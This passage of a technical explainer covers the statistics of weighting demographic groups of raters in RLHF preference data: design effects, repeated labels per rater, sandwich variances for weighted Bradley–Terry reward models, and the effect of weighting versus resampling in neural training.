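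Studies of harmful language find somewhat larger effects, though mostly on particular items. In *PluriHarms* (2026), a collection of harmfulness ratings, 13 demographic and psychological traits explained 2.3% of the variance, or 6.9% when the model included interactions between traits. Most of the variance came from differences between prompts. Those differences are absent when raters judge a single prompt, so traits must explain a larger fraction of the disagreement on any one prompt. But the dataset has only 100 annotators, according to Raj, and the model with interactions used 24 predictors, so part of the 6.9% may reflect patterns specific to those 100 people.

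*PluriHarms* allowed for differences between prompts but not for each annotator's own tendency to rate high or low. Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026), in *Who and What?*, allowed for both in four datasets of offensive, toxic or hateful text. In the two datasets they analysed whole, no annotator characteristic had a clear effect on its own, but several mattered in combination with the text or with another characteristic. In one dataset, for example, hateful words affected older annotators' ratings more than younger annotators'. When they split the annotators of a third dataset into two demographically similar halves, only about half the effects appeared in both.

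Earlier findings on how demographics affect labels are also mixed. *Examining the Utility of Self-disclosure Types for Modeling Annotators of Social Norms* (2025) cites studies that found systematic differences by age, gender, race and education, but also an analysis of eight datasets in which such characteristics explained only a limited part of the variation. For labels of sexism in tweets, *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (2025) found effects of ethnicity and region but no significant effect of gender or age. Differences between tweets accounted for 92% of the variance, and demographics and all other factors accounted for the remaining 8%.

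An R² of 2% would lower Kish's design effect for the invented pool from 1.51 to 1.48, and an R² of 7% would lower it to 1.41. On most questions, differences between groups probably make Kish's formula overstate the loss only slightly. The error is likely to be larger on questions that divide demographic groups, which are also the ones that give a reason for weighting. Unequal variances can matter more than R². In the original example, R² alone lowers the design effect from 1.51 to 1.44, and group C's below-average variance lowers it further to 1.25.

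Weighting can matter even when R² is small. In the original example, the groups explain only 5% of the variance, yet weighting moved the estimate by 3.5 points. R² measures how well a group predicts one person's label, while the bias without weighting depends on the difference between group averages and on how skewed the pool is.

### Many labels from each rater

So far each rater has given one label. When raters answer many questions, a developer may want an average across all the questions, such as how often people choose the longer of two responses. A rater who likes detail will tend to choose the longer response repeatedly. The intraclass correlation ρ measures this consistency as the correlation between two labels from the same rater.

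Suppose a rater gives m labels, each with variance σ². Every pair of labels has covariance ρσ², and there are m(m − 1) ordered pairs, so the sum of the labels has variance

mσ² + m(m − 1)ρσ².

Dividing by m² gives the variance of the rater's average:

(σ² / m) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

If the labels were independent, the variance would be σ² / m. The factor 1 + (m − 1)ρ is therefore the design effect of collecting repeated labels from the same rater. It equals 1 when each rater gives one label or when ρ is zero. When ρ is 1, it equals m, and all of a rater's labels together provide only as much information as a single label.

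Kish multiplied this factor by the one for weighting:

design effect = (1 + CV²) × [1 + (b − 1)ρ],

where b is the average number of observations per cluster, which here means labels per rater. If each of the 1,000 raters in the invented pool gives 40 labels and ρ is assumed to be 0.05, the design effect is 1.514 × 2.95 = 4.47. The 40,000 labels then count as about 8,950 independent, unweighted ones.

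Gabler and colleagues derived almost the same product from their model of equal variances and correlation within clusters. Their exact result has b* in place of b:

b* = Σ_c (sum of the weights in cluster c)² / (sum of all the squared weights).

In a household survey, people in the same cluster can have different weights, which makes b* smaller. For clusters of equal size, b* can't exceed b, so Gabler and colleagues describe Kish's formula as conservative. But a rater has the same weight for every label, so if every rater gives m labels, b* equals m. Kish's formula is then exact under the model rather than conservative.

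The formula can overstate the effective sample size when some raters give many more labels than others. Suppose half the raters in each group give 10 labels and half give 70. The average is still 40 labels per rater, but the label-weighted average, b*, is (10² + 70²) / (10 + 70) = 62.5. The repeated-label factor rises from 2.95 to 4.08, and the effective sample size of the 40,000 labels falls from about 8,950 to about 6,480.

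The loss also depends on differences between the groups. Zipf and Valliant describe a later formula that multiplies each group's term by its own label variance and repeated-label factor. If the three groups chose the longer response 80%, 50% and 20% of the time, with ρ at 0.05 inside each group, the 40,000 labels would have an effective sample size of about 11,600. With rates of 90%, 90% and 50%, it would be about 6,800.

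### Why more labels cannot replace more people

A rater's m labels are worth m / [1 + (m − 1)ρ] independent labels, which approaches 1 / ρ as m grows. With ρ at 0.05, one rater's labels are always worth fewer than 20 independent ones, however many the rater provides. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026), a paper on sample sizes for preference evaluations, inverts the formula to show that matching n₀ independent judgements takes n₀(1 − ρ) / (1 − n₀ρ) judgements from a single cluster. If the cluster is one rater and ρ is 0.05, it takes 19 labels to match 10 independent ones, 57 to match 15 and 361 to match 19.

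The table gives the effective number of labels from the invented pool, using Kish's combined formula.

| Labels per rater | Total labels | ρ = 0.01 | ρ = 0.05 | ρ = 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 660 | 660 | 660 |
| 10 | 10,000 | 6,060 | 4,550 | 2,360 |
| 40 | 40,000 | 19,000 | 8,950 | 3,000 |
| 100 | 100,000 | 33,200 | 11,100 | 3,170 |
| No limit | No limit | 66,000 | 13,200 | 3,300 |

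When ρ is 0.05, increasing the labels per rater from 40 to 80 raises the effective sample size by only 19%. Doubling the number of raters, with the same mix of groups and 40 labels each, doubles the effective sample size.

The same applies to a shortage in one group. Suppose the developer can pay for 3,200 more labels from group C. If the existing 20 raters each give 160 more, the effective total rises from 8,950 to about 10,200. If 80 new raters from group C give 40 each, it rises to about 14,450. More labels from the same 20 people measure their tastes more precisely, but don't reduce the uncertainty about how typical they are of the group.

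Extra labels from the same raters can still help cover more prompts. Kish's formula treats raters as the only clusters, but labels on the same prompt are also alike, as the 92% figure for tweets illustrates. Maurer and colleagues call such data cross-classified because each label belongs to both a person and an item. If every rater answers the same 40 prompts, recruiting more raters will not show how people would respond to other prompts.

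### Evidence on the intraclass correlation

At 40 labels per rater, the effective number of labels in the table varies more than sixfold with ρ, so it would help to know ρ for real raters. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, write that nobody has directly measured the intraclass correlation among RLHF annotators, and they use illustrative values of 0.1 and 0.2. With ρ at 0.1 and clusters of 200, their formula gives a design effect of 20.9, so 1,000 raters count as about 48.

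Each of their clusters, though, is a group of 200 people who might share an employer, a region, working conditions or exposure to distressing content, and each person gives one label. Their ρ measures how alike different people's labels are, whereas the ρ in the table above measures how alike one person's labels are. A dataset could have both kinds of correlation, and a value for one can't be used as a value for the other.

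If poor working conditions push a fraction f of the labels towards one response by δ, they bias the average by fδ, whatever the correlation ρ is.

PRISM contains some indirect evidence about repeated labels from one person. In Raj's analysis, raters' baselines had a variance of 115.7, and scores had a standard deviation of 23.5 around the values predicted from the reward model. Dividing 115.7 by 23.5² gives about 0.21, which would be a high ρ, but it applies to raw scores. Baselines cancel when a rater compares two responses, so ρ for preference labels could be much lower.

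Differences in taste do not cancel. Chen and colleagues estimated how much each PRISM participant's ratings rose with a response's length, measured in standard deviations. The average weight on length was 0.23, and stable differences between participants had a standard deviation of 0.17. They found smaller stable differences for several other features, including refusals and coherence. This evidence depends on their statistical model, and a method with fewer assumptions gave a range for length that included zero.

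These numbers allow a rough estimate of ρ for how often a rater chooses the longer response. The estimate assumes that ratings are normally distributed and ignores all features except length. For a pair of responses with a typical difference in length, an average participant would choose the longer one about 59% of the time. Participants one standard deviation above or below the average would choose it about 66% or 52% of the time. The variance of these rates across participants is about 0.0043, and the variance of a single label is 0.59 × 0.41 = 0.24, so ρ is about 0.02. At that value, the 40,000 labels in the invented pool would count as about 14,800.

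An estimate for length is weak evidence about other quantities. A rater's labels could be more alike when the content is religious or political, or when the rater has a careless habit of picking whichever response comes first. A developer whose data include rater identifiers can avoid choosing a value for ρ by bootstrapping over raters, which means repeatedly drawing whole raters at random, with replacement and with all their labels, and recalculating the estimate each time. The spread of the results then accounts for the correlation between each rater's labels. Chen and colleagues and Raj both resampled participants this way to obtain confidence intervals from PRISM.

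## How unequal weights change the variance of learned rewards

A reward model's scores come from fitted parameters rather than averaged labels, so their variance follows a different formula. When rewards are linear in known features, this formula can be derived in a few steps, and it reduces to Kish's design effect if every group's labels supply the same information about the parameters. Otherwise, the same weights can make some reward differences much less certain and leave others unchanged.

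### The weighted Bradley–Terry likelihood

Suppose the reward is r(x, y) = βᵀφ(x, y), where φ is a list of features and β holds their coefficients. For label i, let z_i be the features of the first response minus those of the second, and let y_i be 1 if the rater preferred the first response and 0 otherwise. The Bradley–Terry model gives the first response a probability of p_i = σ(βᵀz_i). The weighted log-likelihood is

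ℓ(β) = Σ w_i [y_i log p_i + (1 − y_i) log(1 − p_i)].

Setting its gradient to zero gives the equation that the fitted coefficients β̂ solve:

Σ w_i (y_i − p_i) z_i = 0.

Each label affects the coefficients in proportion to its weight and to its distance from the predicted probability. *Fitting Regression Models to Survey Data* (Lumley and Scott, 2017) reports that all the major packages for survey regression solve an equation of this kind. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) also uses one to rank language models from the votes of website visitors, who choose between the answers of two anonymous models. The site showed some pairs more often than others, so the ranking weighted each vote by the inverse of the probability of showing that pair.

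The weighted fit estimates β*, the coefficients that a fit to the whole population would give.

### Deriving the sandwich variance

Let G(β) be the weighted gradient above. Near β* it is roughly a straight line:

G(β̂) ≈ G(β*) − A(β̂ − β*), where A = Σ w_i p_i(1 − p_i) z_i z_iᵀ.

The matrix A is the curvature of the log-likelihood, which measures how sharply the fit worsens as β moves away from its best value. Because G(β̂) is zero, rearranging gives

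β̂ − β* ≈ A⁻¹G(β*).

In large samples A is nearly constant, so the randomness comes from G(β*). Let B be the variance of G(β*). Then

Var(β̂) ≈ A⁻¹BA⁻¹.

This is the sandwich variance, with B as the filling between two copies of A⁻¹. If the labels are independent and the Bradley–Terry model is correct, each y_i has variance p_i(1 − p_i), and its weight is squared, as in the variance of a weighted average:

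B = Σ w_i² p_i(1 − p_i) z_i z_iᵀ.

Each weight appears to the first power in the curvature, A, and squared in the noise term, B. When every weight is 1, A equals B and the variance is A⁻¹.

For two responses whose features differ by c, the estimated reward difference is cᵀβ̂, and its variance is cᵀA⁻¹BA⁻¹c.

A developer estimates B by replacing p_i(1 − p_i) with the squared residual, (y_i − p̂_i)². Chiang and colleagues note that Huber and White showed the sandwich variance remains valid in large samples even when the Bradley–Terry model is wrong. This matters for weighted preference data because one set of rewards can't describe the preferences of groups that disagree.

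The usual estimate of B can still be too large for post-stratified data because it includes differences between groups, which add no noise after post-stratification. In the original example, where 55%, 50% and 20% of groups A, B and C prefer the first response, the usual estimate gives the weighted reward difference a standard error of 0.078. Subtracting each group's average gradient term before squaring removes the differences between groups and lowers the standard error to 0.071.

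If raters give many labels each, the developer should sum each rater's gradient terms before squaring, so that B includes the correlation between labels from the same person. This clusters the standard errors by rater, which is the natural choice here because demographic weights are assigned to people. *RankJudge* (2026), a benchmark for language models that act as judges, instead clusters its Bradley–Terry standard errors by pair.

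### When Kish's design effect is exact

Let J_h be the average information per label in group h, meaning the average of p_i(1 − p_i) z_i z_iᵀ over the group's labels. Suppose every group has the same J and the same coefficients. This would happen if the groups labelled the same mix of prompts and had the same preferences. Then

A = J Σ w_i and B = J Σ w_i²,

and the sandwich variance becomes

A⁻¹BA⁻¹ = J⁻¹ × Σ w_i² / (Σ w_i)².

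The unweighted variance is J⁻¹ / n. Dividing the weighted variance by the unweighted variance gives n Σ w_i² / (Σ w_i)², which is Kish's design effect. This factor is the same for every coefficient and every reward difference.

If 60% of each group in the invented pool prefers the first response in a pair, the reward difference is ln(0.6 / 0.4) = 0.405, and each label supplies 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 units of information. The weights add up to 1,000, and their squares add up to 1,514.

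| | Curvature A | Noise term B | Standard error, √B / A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unweighted | 240 | 240 | 0.065 |
| Weighted | 240 | 363 | 0.079 |

The ratio of the variances is 363 / 240 = 1.51, as Kish's formula predicts.

Kish's formula is exact for a reward model in this case, but weighting has no benefit because the groups agree. Lumley and Scott note more generally that if the model is correct and participation depends only on variables in the model, weighted and unweighted fits estimate the same coefficients, and the unweighted fit is more efficient. In simulations based on real survey data, *Estimation of logistic regression parameters for complex survey data* (2023) found that weighted logistic regression was unbiased but more variable, while the bias of unweighted regression depended on the scenario and the number of coefficients.

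### Software that treats weights as counts

*Weights in statistics* (2020) distinguishes frequency weights from sampling weights. A frequency weight of 6 means that a row stands for six identical observations, while a sampling weight of 6 means that one observed person represents six people in the population. Both give the same estimates, but standard errors are larger with sampling weights because one observation contains less information than six.

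Software designed for frequency weights calculates the variance as A⁻¹, which leaves out the squared weights in B. For the reward difference of 0.405, A is 240, so the software gives a standard error of 1 / √240 = 0.065. This is the unweighted figure, but the true standard error of the weighted estimate is 0.079. A 95% confidence interval calculated from 0.065 would contain the true difference only about 89% of the time.

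The error grows if the weights are not scaled to average 1. For the file of 7,000 copied rows, the software gives a standard error of 0.024, and its 95% interval contains the true difference only about 45% of the time. The sandwich variance, like the effective sample size, does not depend on the scale of the weights, but for the copied file the developer must also treat all copies of a label as one cluster. Lumley and Scott say that standard errors from software not designed for sampling weights are typically of the right order if the weights add up to the sample size. In the invented pool, that holds for a reward difference estimated from all three groups' labels, but not for one estimated only from group C's.

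### Each reward difference has its own effective sample size

Suppose only group C labels prompts in a certain language, and the reward model has a separate coefficient for the difference between two kinds of response to those prompts. The 20 raters each give one label, and 60% prefer the first kind. If each rater has weight w, then

A = 20 × w × 0.24 and B = 20 × w² × 0.24.

The weight cancels in √B / A, so the standard error is 1 / √(20 × 0.24) = 0.46. Raising the weight from 1 to 6 changes neither the estimate nor its standard error, because no other group's labels affect this coefficient. Applying Kish's design effect to the unweighted standard error would give 0.56, which is too high, and treating the weights as counts would give 0.19, which is far too low.

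Treating weights as counts could change a decision. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (Liu, Lu and Sun, 2025) uses standard errors to test whether two answers differ in reward. It also proposes choosing among candidate answers by the lower end of each reward's confidence interval, which penalises answers with uncertain rewards. Here the estimated difference of 0.405 is less than one correct standard error from zero, but more than two standard errors from zero when weights are treated as counts.

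To find the effective sample size for a particular reward difference, compare its variance with the variance from a simple random sample of n people. If the weights average 1 and the model is correct, such a sample would have roughly the curvature A, because the weights reproduce the population's mix of groups. Its variance would be cᵀA⁻¹c, so

design effect for c = cᵀA⁻¹BA⁻¹c / cᵀA⁻¹c.

Lumley and Scott collect such comparisons in a "design-effect matrix", whose eigenvalues they call generalised design effects. For weights that are constant within groups, the ratio has a simpler form. Writing u = A⁻¹c and separating A and B into their group terms gives

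design effect for c = Σ_h s_h w_h, where s_h = n_h w_h uᵀJ_h u / Σ_k n_k w_k uᵀJ_k u.

The fraction s_h is group h's share of the weighted information about this reward difference, so the design effect is an average of the weights. If labels from every group are equally informative, s_h equals the population share W_h and the design effect equals Kish's value of 1.51.

The table applies the formula to coefficients estimated from only some groups' labels. It assumes that 60% prefer the first response in every group that labels the prompts.

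| Groups that label the prompts | Correct weighted standard error | Standard error with weights as counts | Design effect | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 0.079 | 0.065 | 1.51 | 660 |
| A only | 0.077 | 0.083 | 0.86 | 1,167 |
| B and C | 0.161 | 0.102 | 2.50 | 400 |
| C only | 0.456 | 0.186 | 6.00 | 167 |

An effective sample size of 167 means that a simple random sample of 167 people would contain about 20 from group C, the number in the pool. It is not the number of people who labelled the prompts. The effective size for group A exceeds 1,000 because the pool has 700 group A raters, while a random sample of 1,000 would have about 600. The effective sample size for any reward difference must lie between 167 and 1,167, because an average of the weights must lie between the smallest and largest weights.

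Real features usually overlap, so estimates of most reward differences use data from all the groups, to varying degrees. Even without weights, some differences can be estimated much more precisely than others. *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models* (2022) analyses a survey in which 52 people made 750 comparisons among 21 activities. Each activity appeared in about 71 comparisons on average, but "Virtual Meeting" appeared in only 8, so its estimated score was much less certain.

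Weighting can increase the variance of some coefficients in a model more than others. Lumley and Scott used a US health survey to predict a form of high blood pressure from age, sex, ethnicity and sodium intake. Weighting raised the standard error of the intercept from 1.26 to 1.65, which multiplies its variance by 1.7. It doubled the standard error of the difference between women and men in the effect of age below 50, from 0.14 to 0.28, which multiplies the variance by four. In simulations with several sampling designs, *Bayesian Uncertainty Estimation Under Complex Sampling* (2018) found that the intercept had nearly the same design effect as the overall average, while the slope's was usually closer to 1.

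### How regularisation changes the role of weights

The weight cancelled from the group C coefficient only because those 20 labels alone determined that coefficient. Reward models usually need more than the labels to determine their coefficients. Liu and colleagues list 4,096 features for LLaMA 7B, a fairly small language model. With 4,096 coefficients and 1,000 labels, A has no inverse and many sets of coefficients fit equally well. A common remedy is to subtract a penalty, (τ/2) Σ β_k², from the log-likelihood, which shrinks the coefficients towards zero, more strongly for larger τ.

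For the group C coefficient, now called d, the equation to solve becomes

20w × (share preferring the first response − σ(d)) = τd.

Dividing by w shows that weighting these labels by 6 has the same effect as dividing the penalty by 6. The penalty also adds τ to the curvature, so the variance becomes B / (A + τ)². With many coefficients, the matrix A + τI replaces A in the sandwich formula.

The next table uses τ = 4, which is equivalent to a normal prior on the coefficient with mean zero and standard deviation 0.5. The total error combines the standard error with the shrinkage. The table's values are large-sample approximations, so they are rough for 20 raters.

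| True reward difference | Weight for group C | Typical estimate | Standard error | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.41 (60% prefer the first) | 1 | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.31 |
| 0.41 | 6 | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 1.39 (80% prefer the first) | 1 | 0.68 | 0.21 | 0.74 |
| 1.39 | 6 | 1.16 | 0.42 | 0.47 |

A higher weight reduces shrinkage but increases noise, which makes the estimate worse when group C's preference is mild and better when it is strong. Without the penalty, the standard error would be 0.46 for the mild preference and 0.56 for the strong one at either weight.

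With a penalty, the scale of the weights matters too, because multiplying them all by 7 is equivalent to dividing τ by 7. A developer who copies labels to make 7,000 rows and sums the loss over them weakens the regularisation unless they also raise τ. *Design Effect Ratios for Bayesian Survey Models* (Lee, Williams and Savitsky, 2026) compares scaling the weights to average 1 over the whole sample with scaling them to average 1 within each group. Scaling within groups would set every weight in the invented pool to 1 and undo the post-stratification.

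Lee and colleagues study models in which each group has its own coefficient, shrunk towards a common average. When a group has plenty of data, the variance of its coefficient reflects most of the design effect from unequal weights within the group. With little data, the common average largely determines the coefficient, so the weights hardly matter. In their balanced case, with normally distributed outcomes, the variance that shrinkage removes from the group coefficients reappears in the common average. The exact formulas do not apply to the invented pool, where weights vary between groups but not within them.

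They also show that the sandwich variance can mislead when shrinkage is strong. In 4,800 simulated surveys, they compared intervals meant to contain the true value 90% of the time. In the surveys where selection depended on the answers, the uncorrected intervals for a coefficient exposed to the weights contained the true value 65–84% of the time. Correcting them with the sandwich variance raised this rate to 80–89%. Applying the correction to every coefficient lowered the rate for the group coefficients to 11–37%. The third row of the table above has a similar problem, with a standard error of 0.21 but a total error of 0.74, mostly from shrinkage.

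An alternative is to model the groups first and apply the population shares afterwards. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026) gives each language model a baseline skill plus adjustments for a rater's age, ethnicity and political group, then averages the results using census weights. The labels carry no demographic weights during fitting, so the weights do not interfere with the shrinkage. However, the estimate for a small group depends more on the model's assumptions.

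### The weighting built into a Bradley–Terry fit

Demographic weights do not fully determine how much each group influences the rewards, because they correct only the sampling scheme. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that pooling people's comparisons does not recover a neutral human preference. The resulting score depends on the assumed model of labels and the loss function as well as the sampling scheme.

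Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025), in *The Sign Estimator*, worked out how an ordinary Bradley–Terry fit combines people with different preferences. Suppose each person has their own coefficients β, and the aim is to estimate the population's average coefficients. With unlimited data, the single fitted vector β̂ satisfies

E[σ(Xᵀβ̂) X] = E[σ(Xᵀβ) X],

where X is the difference in features between two responses, and the right-hand side averages over people as well as pairs. If X is normally distributed around zero with covariance matrix V, a result called Stein's lemma turns E[σ(Xᵀβ) X] into Vβ × E[σ′(Xᵀβ)] for each person. Applying it to both sides gives

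β̂ ∝ average over people of v(β) β, where v(β) = E[σ′(Xᵀβ)].

The derivative σ′ equals p(1 − p), the variance of a yes-or-no choice. The fit therefore multiplies each person's coefficients by the average variance of that person's choices, which is larger for people whose choices are less certain.

With demographic weights and a separate set of coefficients for each group, β̂ is proportional to Σ_h W_h v_h β_h. The weights set W_h but don't change v_h. Suppose reward differences have a standard deviation of 1 in groups A and B and 3 in group C, whose raters have stronger preferences. Then v_h is 0.207 for A and B but 0.115 for C, so group C has 12% of the total weight but only 7% of Σ_h W_h v_h. Each of its raters still affects the fit 1.7 times as much as a rater in A or B, although group C's coefficients are three times as large.

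When features are normally distributed, people with very strong preferences have a limited but nonzero influence on the fit. The multiplier on their coefficients approaches zero only in inverse proportion to the size of the coefficients, so the product of the two approaches a fixed ceiling. Aouad and colleagues therefore overstate the effect for this case when they conclude that the fit ignores people with extreme preferences in the limit.

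Their example with two responses shows why a ceiling matters. Suppose 70% of people give the first response a reward of 1 relative to the second, and the other 30% give it −4. The average reward is −0.5, which favours the second response. But the majority chooses the first response 73% of the time and the minority chooses it 2% of the time, so the first response wins 51.7% of all comparisons and the fitted model ranks it higher.

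This is a fault only if the developer wants to estimate average reward, in which strong preferences should count for more. For a single pair, the weighted fit matches the population's preference share exactly, with each person's choice counting equally. Why someone chooses consistently also can't be determined from comparisons alone. Aouad and colleagues treat consistent choices as a sign of strong preferences, whereas Liu, Lu and Sun treat them as a sign of expertise or attentiveness. Liu, Lu and Sun's method therefore gives consistent raters more influence over a single shared reward. If groups differ only in consistency, all the β_h point in the same direction, and the ordinary fit recovers that direction with any weights.

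Aouad and colleagues estimate average reward by replacing the usual loss with one that counts how often the model ranks a pair differently from the label. This sign estimator recovers the direction of the average coefficients if preferences are spread symmetrically around their average. In a test with 200 simulated people and 43,834 pairs of answers, it ranked about 8% of pairs differently from the true average reward, compared with 12% for the usual loss. A language model supplied the preferences by imitating survey respondents, so the size of the improvement for real raters is uncertain. The estimator's error bound also shrinks more slowly than usual, with the cube root of the number of labels, so halving it takes about eight times as many labels instead of four.

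## Weighted training of neural models: what the experiments show

The sandwich variance applies to coefficients that solve the weighted fitting equation exactly. Developers instead train large neural networks in thousands of small steps, each using a batch of perhaps 32 labels. They may stop early or continue until the network has memorised every label. The effect of a demographic weight therefore depends on the training procedure as well as on the raters.

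### How weights act in a batch

Each training step uses a batch to estimate the gradient, the direction of parameter change that raises the loss fastest. It then moves the parameters the opposite way, and the learning rate sets the size of the step. Multiplying each label's loss by its weight gives the right gradient on average, but the estimates vary more from batch to batch.

An, Ying and Zhu (2020), in *Why resampling outperforms reweighting for correcting sampling bias with stochastic gradients*, compared weighting with resampling, which picks labels from each group at the rate of its population share and counts them all equally. Let g_h² be the average squared size of the gradient from a group h label. For a single random label, the average squared gradient is

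Σ_h (W_h² / a_h) g_h² with weighting, and Σ_h W_h g_h² with resampling.

Subtracting the square of the average gradient, which is the same for both methods, gives the two variances. Near the end of training, the average gradient is close to zero. If g_h² is also equal across groups, the ratio of the variances is Kish's design effect, Σ_h W_h² / a_h. For the invented pool of 700, 280 and 20 raters, this ratio is 1.51, so a weighted batch of 32 labels is about as noisy as a resampled batch of 21.

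Li, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Upsample or Upweight?*, derived the same sum for training on several languages. They state as a general theorem that weighting has at least as much variance as resampling, but the formulas above show that this depends on the gradients. If group C's gradients were close to zero, weighting would be less noisy, because it shrinks the gradients from group A.

The noise is also uneven across batches. Group C supplies 2% of the invented pool's labels, so about half of all batches of 32 contain none. Each group C label counts as much as seven labels from group A. The table compares three ways of training in batches of 32.

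| Method | Group C labels per batch | Batches with none | Group C's average share of an update | Standard deviation of that share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight the loss, divide by 32 | 0.64 | 52% | 12% | 15 points |
| Weight the loss, divide by the batch's total weight | 0.64 | 52% | 10.5% | 12 points |
| Resample to population shares | 3.84 | 2% | 12% | 6 points |

Dividing by the total weight in each batch keeps the size of the updates steady, but it also reduces the effect of the weights. Batches with group C labels have a larger total weight, so the division shrinks those updates more. The problem grows as batches get smaller. Group C's average share falls to 7.5% in batches of 8 and to 2% in batches of one, where the weight cancels as if there were no weighting. A developer who splits each batch into pieces to save memory should divide by the total weight of the whole batch, not of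 each piece.

Large weights also limit the learning rate. An and colleagues analysed a loss with two valleys, each shaped by one group's labels. The group with the deeper valley made up 60% of the population but only 10% of the sample, so its weight was 6, the same as group C's. Their condition for training to remain in that valley simplifies to a learning rate of at most 2 / w_h with weighting, which is one third here, and at most 2 with resampling. At a learning rate of 0.5, weighted training started near the bottom of the deeper valley and soon moved to the shallower one, while resampled training stayed. In a second example, with straight-sided valleys, weighted training also moved to the shallower valley at a rate of 0.12.

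### Resampling and copying

*Constant Step Size Least-Mean-Square* (2014), a paper on stochastic gradient methods, had already noted that weighting a rare class makes its gradients huge, whereas sampling it more often leaves them unchanged. Copying labels is a form of resampling if the developer shuffles the copies. In the invented pool's 7,000-row file, group C supplies 12% of a typical batch.

Experiments generally favour resampling over weighting, though most of them rebalance outcomes or languages rather than groups of people. An and colleagues trained a small network to predict which bank customers would sign up for a deposit, as about one in nine did. They measured the chance that the network ranked a random customer who signed up above a random one who did not. Averaged over ten runs, this was 0.952 with resampling, 0.931 with weighting and 0.928 with neither. Li and colleagues trained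 a translation model on 56 million English-to-Czech sentence pairs and 600,000 English-to-Romanian ones. The size of the gradient varied more between batches with weighting (a variance of 2.25) than with resampling (0.62), and the model learned faster with resampling.

Resampling has its own risk, which is overfitting to the labels it repeats most. In one pass through the file of 7,000 rows, the network trains on each group C label 42 times and each group A label only 6 times. In a similar experiment with French and Romanian, Li and colleagues found that heavy resampling made the model overfit the Romanian data before it had finished learning French. Their remedy is to resample heavily at first and then return to the original proportions. However, *A systematic study of the class imbalance problem in convolutional neural networks* (2017) found no overfitting from repeated examples in any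 of its image datasets.

None of these methods adds raters, so the invented pool's effective sample size stays at about 660. Resampling reduces the noise from the choice of batches, which a developer could also reduce with larger batches or a lower learning rate. Li and colleagues found that weighting and resampling eventually reached the same validation loss.

### Networks that fit every label

Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs in 10,000 small photographs, giving one class up to 256 times the weight of the other. The weights strongly affected how many test images the network called dogs early in training, but this effect had disappeared after 1,000 passes over the data. Networks trained with different class weights agreed on 82% of test images, about as often as networks that differed only in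 their random starting point (78%).

The logistic loss explains why. Suppose the model scores the correct answer higher by a margin z. The label's pull on the parameters is proportional to w × σ(−z), which for large z is close to

w e^(−z) = e^(−(z − ln w)).

A weight of 6 therefore acts like a shift of ln 6, or about 1.8, in the margin. This matters when margins are 2 or 3. But a network that can fit every label keeps lowering its loss by making all the margins larger, and the shift has little effect once they reach 50. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) analysed this behaviour formally in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*.

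Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021) point out in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* that copying data points has the same weakness. When a straight boundary can separate the data, training approaches the boundary with the largest possible distance to the nearest point, and a second copy of a point does not move it. They replaced the logistic loss with one whose tail falls more slowly, which restored the effect of the weights and improved test accuracy by up to 9% over the weighted standard loss.

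Byrd and Lipton found that a penalty on large parameters also restored some of the effect of weighting, but dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, did not. Discarding examples from one class did change the predictions, because it removes examples instead of reweighting them. Later evidence is mixed. According to *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026), which describes a software library for robust training, one study found that discarding majority examples worked in very large networks where upweighting minority examples failed, while another found both approaches competitive on common benchmarks.

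For preference labels, whether the weights keep their effect depends on whether the network can fit every label. In the invented pool it can't, because the raters disagree about the same question, so the weights keep their effect however long training lasts. In PRISM, participants wrote their own prompts and two people rarely judged the same pair, so a large network could memorise nearly every label. It would also memorise a good deal of noise, since the 7-billion-parameter reward model Raj trained on PRISM predicted only 64% of the labels from raters it had not seen.

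The length of training matters too. Byrd and Lipton also fine-tuned BERT, an early language model, to recognise paraphrases. Developers normally stop after three or four passes through the training data, but the effect of the more extreme weights took over 100 passes to settle. Ordinary fine-tuning may therefore end long before the weights stop affecting the model.

In *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (2026), Oh, Deepak and colleagues fine-tuned a separate reward model for each of seven countries in PRISM. They set each label's weight according to how strongly a general reward model disagreed with it, not by population share. Average accuracy was 62.1% with equal weights, 61.1% when the labels with the strongest disagreement counted for less, and 56.6% when they counted for more. For South Africa, accuracy differed by 14 points between the two weighted versions.

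Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model directly on the labels, without a separate reward model. It uses the Bradley–Terry loss, with a reward based on how much more probable the model makes a response than its starting version did. *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (2024) explains that DPO tends to push the predicted probability of each preferred response towards 1, while the term meant to keep the model near its starting point tends to have little effect. This encourages margins to keep growing, which weakens the effect of weighting. However, *No Preference Left Behind* (2024) found that when preferences conflicted, margins grew for majority labels but stayed negative and worsened for minority ones. That model was far from fitting every label, so weighting the labels could still have changed which ones it fitted.

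### Upweighting minorities in reward models

Zhao, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *PAFO*, tested upweighting in personalised reward models, which receive information about the user along with the prompt. They used two datasets, Personal-LLM and DSP. In each, the minority was 15% of users and was defined by preferences rather than demographics.

| Dataset | Training | Minority accuracy | Majority accuracy | Overall accuracy |
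|---|---|---|---|---|
| DSP | Unweighted | 69.7% | 78.4% | 77.1% |
| DSP | Minority upweighted | 72.7% | 76.4% | 75.8% |
| Personal-LLM | Unweighted | 70.3% | 89.3% | 86.5% |
| Personal-LLM | Minority upweighted | 73.3% | 90.1% | 87.6% |

For DSP, weighting produced the trade-off expected when one model serves groups that disagree. Minority accuracy rose by 3.1 points and majority accuracy fell by 2.0. Because the majority is 85% of users, overall accuracy fell by 1.3 points. Further training on minority labels alone, which resembles giving the majority a weight of zero, raised minority accuracy to 82.7% but cut majority accuracy to 49.4%.

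The gain for both groups on Personal-LLM is harder to explain as a compromise between them. It could be a side effect of weighting on training, or it could be chance, and the results table has no margins of error. Neither dataset provides a test of post-stratification, because the minority already had its correct share of the users. Upweighting gave it more than that share to make accuracy more equal.

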